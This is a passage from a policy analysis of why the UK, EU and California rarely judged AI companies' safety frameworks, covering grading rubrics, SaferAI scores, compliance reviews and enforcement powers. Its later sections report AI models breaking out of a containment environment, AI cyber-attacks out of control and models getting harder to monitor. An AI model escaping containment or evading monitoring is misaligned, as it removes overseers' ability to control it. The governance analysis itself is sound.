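A gentler example is AISI's December 2025 report on two years of testing, which described uneven protection across companies but also "huge strides", according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. The praise had some basis, since AISI's testers needed much longer than before to get past the safeguards, though a sceptic might read it as a courtesy to the companies.

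No known source shows staff at AISI or any other institute toning down a criticism to keep access. This is not very reassuring, because a softened report looks much like one that was mild from the start. A researcher could check for softening by comparing drafts with the published versions, or by comparing AISI's reports on models it needs permission to test with its reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. If AISI were consistently harsher about open-weight models despite similar test results, dependence on goodwill would be a likely reason.

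Companies may also react differently to criticism of their frameworks than to criticism of their models. When AISI finds a way past a model's safeguards, the company can fix the weakness and thank the institute. If AISI said that a framework's threshold was too high, it would be questioning the judgement of the company's leaders, and competitors or lawyers could quote the criticism. Even so, Anthropic is unlikely to have minded a comment about an unclear threshold more than a report that its model had harmed outsiders.

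The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its good relations with others and its status as "a trusted, independent technical body". The same passage supports third-party assessments of whether developers' safety practices are adequate. The think tank was worried about giving AISI legal powers, not about AISI publishing its opinions, and it was not speaking for the government. But officials who shared this concern might have preferred to let others judge developers' safety practices.

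### Officials, companies and conflicts of interest

Some people have also asked whether officials and companies are too close. In 2023, when an MP asked Clifford whether the companies understood the risk of bias, he said it was not his job to speak for them because he would be "sitting on the other side of the table". He later advised the prime minister on AI, and he chaired ARIA, the public research funding agency. On 2 September 2026, he announced that he was joining Anthropic.

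Two days later, Chi Onwurah wrote to the government, calling the plan for Clifford to hold both positions "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made beforehand and how they would stop Anthropic from gaining commercially valuable information. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him step out of certain decisions.

McDonald replied that officials had learned of the job on 31 July and agreed on safeguards in August. Clifford had decided on 6 September to resign as chair, but would stay until 6 November under tighter rules. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic in that period, and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to consider stronger processes for handling conflicts, but did not say what kind of conflict would be too serious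 to manage.

Onwurah's questions were reasonable, but they don't help explain why officials rarely reviewed frameworks. ARIA funds research and doesn't judge company policies. Clifford had left his summit role almost three years before he joined Anthropic, and neither letter suggests that the company influenced his work there. Showing influence would require more direct evidence, such as a record of an official with ties to a company arguing against a review of its framework.

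Anthropic has another link to Parliament through Lord Booth-Smith, a member of the House of Lords. The witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) hearing on 13 October gives his job as Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, was due to appear an hour after him. MPs asked the four companies at the hearing how they worked with AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It is fair to ask about Lord Booth-Smith's two positions, but they don't show that he or Anthropic affected what AISI published.

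People also move from companies into government, and Britain got some of its expertise this way. Mian told MPs in 2023 that the government was hiring from industry, and that people there recognised that companies shouldn't mark their own homework. Donelan described an exchange programme that would also send civil servants into companies. A former employee of an AI company may know which of its promises are weak, but may be reluctant to embarrass former colleagues or a future employer.

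Interviews with officials could help show how much any of this mattered, but no published interview or survey study appears to have asked them why they did not review the frameworks. Clifford told MPs in 2023 that, "for obvious reasons", he would not discuss the content of the summit negotiations, so researchers would probably have to offer anonymity. They would also need to ask about summits, model access and career prospects separately, because an official who said "we didn't want to upset the companies" could have any of the three in mind.

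## What outside graders found in the documents

Another possible explanation is that the frameworks were too vague to evaluate. We can test this without interviewing officials, because people outside government have been grading companies' safety policies since 2023. If vagueness was the obstacle, those graders should have left many questions unanswered or disagreed widely about the answers.

### The 2023 review and the 2024 rubric

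The first attempt came soon after the UK asked companies to publish their policies. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh and other academics compared each company's statement with 42 practices from the government's guide ahead of the Bletchley summit. The guide had come out only five days before the summit, so they probably only checked quickly which practices each company mentioned. Even so, it was the sort of comparison that officials had said others would make.

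Alaga and his co-authors, who worked at GovAI, wanted to give governments, academics and civil society a better tool. Only four companies had published frameworks by then. Their rubric has seven criteria in three groups:

- **Effectiveness:** whether there is good evidence that the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and whether it allows for uncertainty.
- **Adherence:** how hard the commitments are to meet, how likely the company is to comply, and whether the staff responsible have enough power.
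- **Assurance:** whether outsiders can understand the commitments, and whether anyone outside the company scrutinises them.

Graders apply the criteria using 21 more detailed indicators and give a grade from A to F on each criterion. An A means any further improvement would be marginal, and an F means almost every part needs work. The grade also depends on whether the company's effort matches the stakes.

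Alaga and colleagues suggested three ways to use the rubric. Outside researchers could fill it in as a survey. In a Delphi study, experts could grade a framework separately, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then revise their grades. Or an auditor could grade it with access to confidential information and key staff. A government could have tried the first two using only the published text.

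They also thought scores might be inconsistent, because many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, and that graders might struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart. The grades printed in the paper are made-up samples, so they don't show whether real graders would agree. They still thought that regulators might one day have to judge frameworks and should start practising. No government seems to have published grades based on the rubric.

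### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve companies that METR had counted. They did the work at SaferAI, a small research non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They took their 65 criteria from a proposal for managing AI risk that adapts methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

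The criteria fall into four dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers and works out how they could cause harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company would accept and which measurements would show that it was reaching that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks that staff follow the rules.

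For each criterion, a framework could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A company that never mentioned the subject got 0%, and one that barely acknowledged it got 10%. A score of 50% meant decent information with important gaps. The graders gave lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will".

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency across companies. The team made 780 judgements and published quotations, reasons and suggested improvements for each.

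| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
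| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best practice of all twelve combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The last row combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied every best practice among its peers would therefore score 54%, triple the median.

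None of the twelve companies stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. None scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified, or for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get past them.

These percentages measure the frameworks against an aspirational standard, which the graders deliberately took from industries with decades of practice. A framework that scores 18% is a long way from that standard, but it isn't necessarily worthless.

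### Scoring a vague clause and a precise one

To meet one of the 65 criteria, a company must clearly describe the most risk it is willing to accept for every type of risk it covers. It can use words instead of numbers, for example by describing a scenario it would not allow.

Google DeepMind wrote that its thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", a clause the grader scored at 10%. Google got some credit for addressing the subject of a risk limit, but it didn't define "heightened" or "severe", so readers can't tell which outcomes the company would refuse to accept. The grader also checked whether the limit covered every type of risk. Google explicitly set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, because it considered its thresholds there exploratory.

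Meta listed the catastrophic outcomes that it must try to prevent, including "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations" through large-scale fraud and scams. This counts as a limit because a reader could recognise the event if it happened. Meta also listed such outcomes for each type of risk in its framework, so it passes the second check too. It scores 75%, and probably loses the other 25% because words like "widespread" don't specify the size of the damage.

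Under a related criterion, Stelling and colleagues check whether a company states the same limit in numbers, for example less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million of economic damage in a year. Meta scored 10% because it only expressed a hope that researchers would get better at quantifying risks. Its combined score for setting a risk tolerance was 22%, still the highest of the twelve.

The 65 criteria don't count equally, but if they did, raising Google's score on the first one from 10% to 75% would add 1 percentage point to its total, about the gap between Google and Meta. So a company could improve its position by rewriting a few clauses, without necessarily making its models safer.

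### How much depends on the weights

The graders gave the four dimensions equal weight, and weighted the criteria within each dimension by how important they thought each one was. Readers can use the table to recalculate the averages with different weights for the dimensions. Without governance, OpenAI moves into first place with an average of (32 + 28 + 38) ÷ 3 = 33%, compared with (26 + 21 + 41) ÷ 3 = 29% for Anthropic. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, falls from third to fifth. If governance counts double instead, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grows from one point to almost four.

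No company scored above 49% in any dimension, so no weighting of the dimensions could give any company more than 49% overall. Different weights could change the order of companies with similar scores, but every framework would still fall well short of the standard.

The graders disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which is another reason for some caution about G42's position. G42 also has some of the top marks that went into the 54% figure, including 90% for its risk committee.

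### How far graders agreed

The SaferAI team repeated its reviews until few disagreements remained, but it doesn't report how often the graders agreed at first, so we don't know how often two people working separately would choose the same score. The team accepts that reasonable evaluators might differ, particularly over whether a company has "partially" or "moderately" addressed a criterion. Those two ratings are 25 points apart.

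According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), METR found requirements on how often to test models in nine of the twelve frameworks. Yet SaferAI gave seven of the twelve a score of 10% or less on that subject, including at least four of the nine. METR recorded whether companies had included common elements, while SaferAI scored how firm and detailed those elements were, so the two groups could have read the sentences the same way and still produced these results.

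AI Lab Watch, an online scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta a point ahead. The scores are not directly comparable, because AI Lab Watch also considers what companies do beyond their frameworks, such as safety research. Testing whether graders can agree about vague wording would require several of them to score the same text independently with the same rubric, and to publish their first answers.

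### The 2026 grades

The newest full grading is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

Anthropic got a B- for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies had not published a framework. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, while Z.ai (which signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, partly because reviewers credited their dedicated safety teams.

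The first five companies ranked in almost the same order as in SaferAI's study, with only Google and Meta swapping places. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks, although the experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the experts agreed.

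The same company can look much better in one grading than in another. Anthropic received a B- in one and 34% in another, although the two covered similar subjects. The results differ partly because the experts graded a later version of its framework, and partly because the scales differ. An official who published a single grade would have had to explain what it meant, and might still have seen it misreported.

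One of the seven experts, David Krueger, was a founding research director at AISI. Not every expert graded every area, and the institute doesn't say whether he graded the frameworks. But his place on the panel shows that a former AISI director was willing to grade companies publicly.

In a separate assessment published in April 2026, UC Berkeley researchers compared the practices of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with those recommended for managing the risks of general-purpose AI, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The companies followed the recommended practices to varying degrees, and the researchers asked for better documentation and controls.

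### Whether revisions made the frameworks clearer

Companies have a mixed record of making their frameworks more precise. Google DeepMind and xAI revised theirs while Stelling and colleagues were working, and both replaced some specific wording with vaguer wording. More precise frameworks would have made vagueness a weaker excuse over time for not evaluating them.

Google's earlier version set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example. The later one refers only to "historical rates". It also refers to an "appropriate governance function" where the earlier version named three internal councils that might review Google's decisions. In February 2025, xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, it had changed this to "may notify". It also dropped specific capability thresholds that were in its draft,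 after releasing Grok 4, a model that exceeded the ones for hacking.

Some later revisions added detail. The Future of Life Institute credits Google with covering manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models, and Meta with explaining more about how harm could happen. Anthropic now has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which quantifies large-scale harm, including more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion of damage.

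The frameworks generally came to cover more subjects, but the institute found that thresholds were still rarely quantitative. It also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development unilaterally, which were among the most important in the frameworks.

SaferAI's score for Meta rose from 14% to 22% in a year, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). But during that time SaferAI stopped counting other published material, such as research papers, and began grading only the frameworks, so the rise may not mean that Meta's framework improved.

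### Vagueness did not prevent content review

The graders scored vague clauses too. SaferAI published a score for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. Its scale covered companies that mentioned a subject without saying anything useful about it, and vague wording lowered the score. By the rough estimate above, one government reviewer could have done the same in a few months.

Stelling and colleagues assessed whether companies had described the right processes, not whether those processes would work, so theirs was not quite a full content review. A company could score well for defining a threshold even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model. They write that they would need internal documents and data on how well safeguards perform to judge whether the processes would work.

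The experts in the 2026 index went a little further and judged whether some frameworks would work, although their published reasons are short. They considered Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate, and one wrote that xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding" because nobody had clear authority to act on them.

Vagueness probably made evaluating the frameworks more awkward for officials than for non-profits. When a company doesn't state how much risk it would accept, the reviewer has to supply a standard. SaferAI could borrow one from nuclear power and aviation, but ministers had given British officials none. Officials could still have reported, as SaferAI did, that a company had left its limit undefined.

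Officials don't seem to have said more about the clearer frameworks either. Clark praised Google's framework before Google made it vaguer, but she was answering a question about Google, so her praise is weak evidence that clearer frameworks drew more comment.

### Vagueness does obstruct compliance review

Checking whether a company has kept its promises is harder when the promises are vague. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's policy at the time, in which Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would comply whether or not it consulted anyone, so even a reviewer with access to every company email could not show that it had broken this promise.

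The South Korean company Naver said it would evaluate its models every three months, or when their performance increased sixfold. A reviewer could check the three-month schedule against a list of test dates. SaferAI gave this commitment 90%, but it gave Naver's framework, which left out almost everything else, only 10% overall.

Outsiders without special access have caught at least one company breaking a promise. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, which people could see was missing. They could not have identified a breach if xAI had promised only to share results "as appropriate".

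Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewing vague commitments could become a box-ticking exercise, because so many kinds of behaviour would pass. The reviewer might also have to report that there was too little information to decide. Neither result would help the public much, and a pass could do harm if people took it to mean that the company was safe.

A company can reduce the problem by turning each promise into specific tasks, known as controls. Suppose it promises to keep its safety case accurate after releasing a model. It could name two employees to monitor the safety case, review every three months how the model might cause harm, and hold a meeting after each release. A reviewer can then check whether the company did each task.

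However, the company or a firm it hires would normally write the controls. If the controls were too easy to meet, the company could pass every check without achieving what its original promise implied. The reviewer would be testing the company's own interpretation of that promise, which the public might never see. Publishing the controls would help, as long as they did not reveal security details.

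So vagueness is a reasonable explanation for why governments did few compliance reviews, but so is lack of access to company records. To check Naver's testing dates, for example, a reviewer would need records of them, and AISI had no legal right to such records, even where a company's promise was clear.

### Proposals for outside reviewers

Companies could hire outsiders to do compliance reviews. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to this when Homewood and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025. Anthropic's reviews were to take place about once a year and check only whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. Its February 2026 policy also has a section on external review of its risk reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models.

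No single type of firm has all the skills needed. The big accounting firms can do compliance reviews and handle secrets, but have little experience of frontier AI. Specialist testers such as METR understand the models, but had never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues, who include a METR employee, suggest combining the two. Reviewers could start with organisation charts and board minutes, then add internal reports, staff interviews and, in the most thorough version, technical records such as system logs. They recommend annual reviews for companies that want to do more than the minimum.

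The paper describes several ways a review could go wrong. Reviewers might leak secrets or misuse what they learn, as when an insider at Amazon's cloud business found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access a bank's data. Staff might not speak openly for fear of retaliation. A reviewing firm that wants to keep a large client might be too lenient. Giving reviewers more access makes their findings more reliable but raises the cost and the security risk.

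In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a broader system in which auditors would check companies' safety claims and compare their practices with their own policies, the law and industry best practice. This would combine compliance review with parts of content review and model testing. The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches current best practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential material and look at the whole organisation. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third and fourth levels.

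The proposal for private auditors is meant partly to keep society from relying entirely on governments for technical expertise. An official body would oversee the auditors and approve their standards, so officials could improve the quality of reviews without endorsing a particular company's framework. Under a voluntary system, though, the companies with the most to hide could decline to hire an auditor. Some laws now require audits for the companies they cover.

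### The case for flexible wording

Companies have a serious argument for making their commitments flexible. Nobody knows exactly which tests will detect a dangerous capability or which safeguards will work on models that don't exist yet. A company that committed to a precise test in 2023 might have had to keep using it long after learning it was useless. OpenAI acknowledged this uncertainty in its first framework, calling its risk thresholds "speculative" and saying it would keep refining them.

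Companies also worry about competitors. GovAI reports that Anthropic justified its February 2026 rewrite by arguing that the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do. A firm promise to pause might only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But this is a reason not to make certain promises at all, and a company can make that argument without vague language.

Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that rigid commitments could distort how companies assess risk. Flexible wording may suit a framework meant mainly to help a company learn, but it works much less well if outsiders are supposed to hold the company to the framework. The graders think current frameworks are closer to the first kind, but don't say which kind companies ought to write. They also praise Anthropic for publishing its reasons when it dropped its promise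 of a unilateral pause, which helped readers see whether the company was learning or retreating.

Scientific uncertainty excuses some gaps better than others. In risk analysis and evaluation, a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet invented the methods that a higher score would require. In governance, it would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, although a company can appoint an auditor without understanding its next model.

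Companies can also be precise about how they will change their plans. Google wrote that it expected its security measures "to evolve substantially". Homewood and colleagues suggest that Google could name the sources it would rely on, explain how it would choose new measures and say who would be responsible for introducing them. Google could still change its security, and a reviewer could check whether it had followed its own process.

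The 54% figure may not be an easy target, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Companies with less capable models may find it easier to make strict promises because they don't expect to have to keep them soon. The same promises could delay the next release at OpenAI or Anthropic.

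## What happened where the law provided for review

By the end of 2026, officials in the European Union and California had legal powers over AI companies that British officials lacked. If governments had said little about the frameworks mainly because no one had been assigned to review them, reviews of individual companies' frameworks should have started to appear in these two places. The European Union is the better test, because companies tell its AI Office about their frameworks and the office can demand more information.

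### What companies send to Brussels

Under the EU AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control over AI. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission's *General FAQ* says that signatories benefit from "increased trust", while other companies must find another way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

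That chapter, which anyone can read in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, begins with a commitment to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. In its framework, a company must:

- explain at which points in a model's life it will run extra tests, and why it chose those points
- describe and justify the criteria it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable, including a series of risk tiers
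- outline the safeguards it would need at each tier
- estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that its models have reached so far
- say whether input from outsiders, including governments, affects its decisions to go ahead with a model, and how
- say who in the company is responsible for managing the risks.

The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. When it updates the framework, it must record what it changed and why. It must also send the AI Office a report on each model before marketing it, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The report covers the model's characteristics, the company's risk assessment and its safeguards. The AI Office can therefore compare a company's general policy with an account of how the company applied it, whereas the outside graders had only the published policy.

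### How far the AI Office can judge a framework

The AI Office doesn't have to approve a framework, and a company can release a model without waiting for the office's opinion. But the Code gives officials grounds for objecting to a weak framework. Outside graders could only mark down Google DeepMind's criterion of "heightened risk of severe harm" as vague, but an official could ask Google to justify it and, because the Code calls for measurable tiers, to explain how the company would know that a model had reached one.

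The phrase "state of the art" also helps, because it gives officials a kind of standard that AISI never had. A reviewer can show that a framework falls short just by pointing to a rival that does better. Such rivals should be easy to find, since SaferAI's scores varied widely between companies. But the standard depends heavily on what the industry already does, so if no company states how much risk it would accept, none of them is behind the others on that point.

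The companies still choose their own criteria. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Code leaves them discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. She thinks this is defensible because it guards against underestimating the model. But it is a choice to risk overestimating the model instead, and OpenAI didn't have to present it as a choice. She thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards, and proposes instead that the AI Office publish a list of the points where companies make such choices and get them to record what they decided and why.

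The companies' duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Pisonero Hernández reported that Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said requests for information would "become mandatory" only in August 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, and order a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

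A fine would take time because under the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which came into force on 10 August, a company can see the Commission's file and respond in writing to preliminary findings. Unlike a think tank publishing a low grade, officials who wanted to call a framework inadequate in a formal decision would need an argument that could withstand a challenge from the company's lawyers.

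The AI Office could also criticise a framework without the public finding out, because the Act protects the confidentiality of what companies send it. If a company lowered a threshold after a critical letter from the Office, outsiders might see only the new threshold. The lack of published reviews is therefore weaker evidence of inaction by the Office than it would be for a body that could not communicate with companies confidentially.

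### What the AI Office has asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies. The Office asked providers of the most capable models additional questions about how they meet their duties on systemic risk.

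Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how they monitor models after release, how much access they give outside testers, and what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders. Some providers didn't get these questions because the Commission had already been talking closely with them. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine the company for not responding.

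These questions are mainly about what companies do. Officials could compare the answers with the companies' frameworks, which would be compliance review, but they didn't say they planned to. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. OpenAI had disclosed the month before that its models had broken out of such an environment and into Hugging Face, so the incident may well have influenced even this first round.

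In October, the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the requests followed several cyber-attacks by AI systems that had gone out of control. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), says both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. This is the closest thing to an official European verdict on company documents. But officials were judging whether the companies had told them enough, which doesn't show whether they thought the companies' frameworks would keep risk acceptable.

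The Commission gave more detail in November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked the companies to report every case in which a model breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The Commission was also asking about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

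Some of the questions came from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who support enforcement of the Act. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is one of the academics who compared companies' policies with the British government's guide in 2023, so the AI Office can get advice from someone who has already reviewed frameworks, or at least their predecessors.

Almost all of these questions concern incidents and conduct. The question about risk assessment comes closest to the frameworks' text, because companies use their frameworks to explain how they assess risk. If OpenAI or Anthropic answered it by sending a revised framework, officials would have to review the content to decide whether the revision was good enough.

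### The investigations reported in December

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal case.

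Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Commission can use the Act against companies for incidents during testing. Companies that signed the Code agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including the period before release. That may help the Commission argue that it expected more of them, but the Code is voluntary and can't extend the law.

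If the Commission brought this case, it would have to explain what an adequate risk assessment would have included, which would come close to reviewing the content of a framework. But it would start from an attack that had already happened and judge how the companies handled one known danger. A review of the whole framework would also cover dangers that had not yet caused an incident.

Powers of this kind let the AI Office get information without depending on a company's goodwill, but they don't free the Commission from political pressure. Soares reports that when the Commission announced it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". The AI Office's superiors may still worry about how Washington will react.

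Campaigners want it to use the powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". Three civil society groups warned in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build its capacity to check those declarations.

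Four months after the powers took effect, the AI Office doesn't appear to have published a judgement of any company's framework. This may only mean that the work is slow. The office's safety team had 38 people in July, and replies to its questions were still arriving in the autumn. But the office could choose what to ask about first, and it asked about security, outside testing, monitoring and incidents. It doesn't seem to have started by asking whether the companies' thresholds were set at the right level.

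### What California makes companies publish

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, several months before the EU could enforce its own law on safety frameworks. It applies to developers of the largest models, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, protect against it, respond to dangerous incidents and prevent unauthorised access to their systems, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

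The framework must also cover the company's use of outside evaluators and its internal use of its own models, according to the National Law Review. The company must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a report that includes the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

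The state's attorney general can sue a company for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish, makes false statements about its risks or breaks its own framework. SB 53 therefore provides for existence checks and compliance review. No official has to decide whether a framework is good enough, and the attorney general can't sue a company simply because its thresholds are too high.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply by publishing a framework that says it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company could also drop any promise it later found inconvenient by publishing a new version. The first example is extreme, and a company that tried it would attract a lot of bad publicity, but nobody in the state government has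 the task of rejecting the document.

The Midas Project, the watchdog that had tracked the Seoul deadline, made an early complaint in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company treated as High risk for cybersecurity. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any such model, and said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work autonomously for long periods.

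Vague promises make compliance hard to review. To settle the argument, the attorney general would have had to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant before deciding whether the company had obeyed it. Nothing suggests that the attorney general ruled on the complaint. In November 2026, the governor's office and a group of policy researchers each described the law's first year. Neither mentioned a case under it, which is weak evidence that there had been none. An investigation could be under way in private.

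### Why California chose disclosure over approval

California's legislators had already tried to go further in 2024, when they passed SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have had to decide whether a company's precautions were good enough. It would also have made developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and show the attorney general the full audit report on request, according to LegiPlex, which tracks legislation.

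Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for, and might give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for an alternative. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, rewrote SB 53 to follow that approach. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he said the new bill would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law, and linked to the Seoul text.

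*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest defence of the approach. AI changes so quickly that a government that acts too early may get stuck with rules that don't work, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so legislators let them design their own precautions and made them disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use the findings to write better rules. On this view, SB 53 was meant as a first step, and an official who rejected frameworks in 2026 would have been enforcing a standard before anyone knew what it should be.

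Some contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since taken jobs with companies the law covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the governor's expert group, is now at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project is at OpenAI. Another contributor moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The paper discloses all of these moves. They don't make its argument wrong, but readers should know about them because the companies benefit from flexible rules.

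Critics of SB 53 mostly attack its provisions for verification. In July 2025, the bill still required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The final law doesn't require them. The committee noted that by September legislators had made changes to address opponents' concerns, but this doesn't establish who wanted the audits removed. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that without robust third-party verification, the state might catch only fairly egregious violations.

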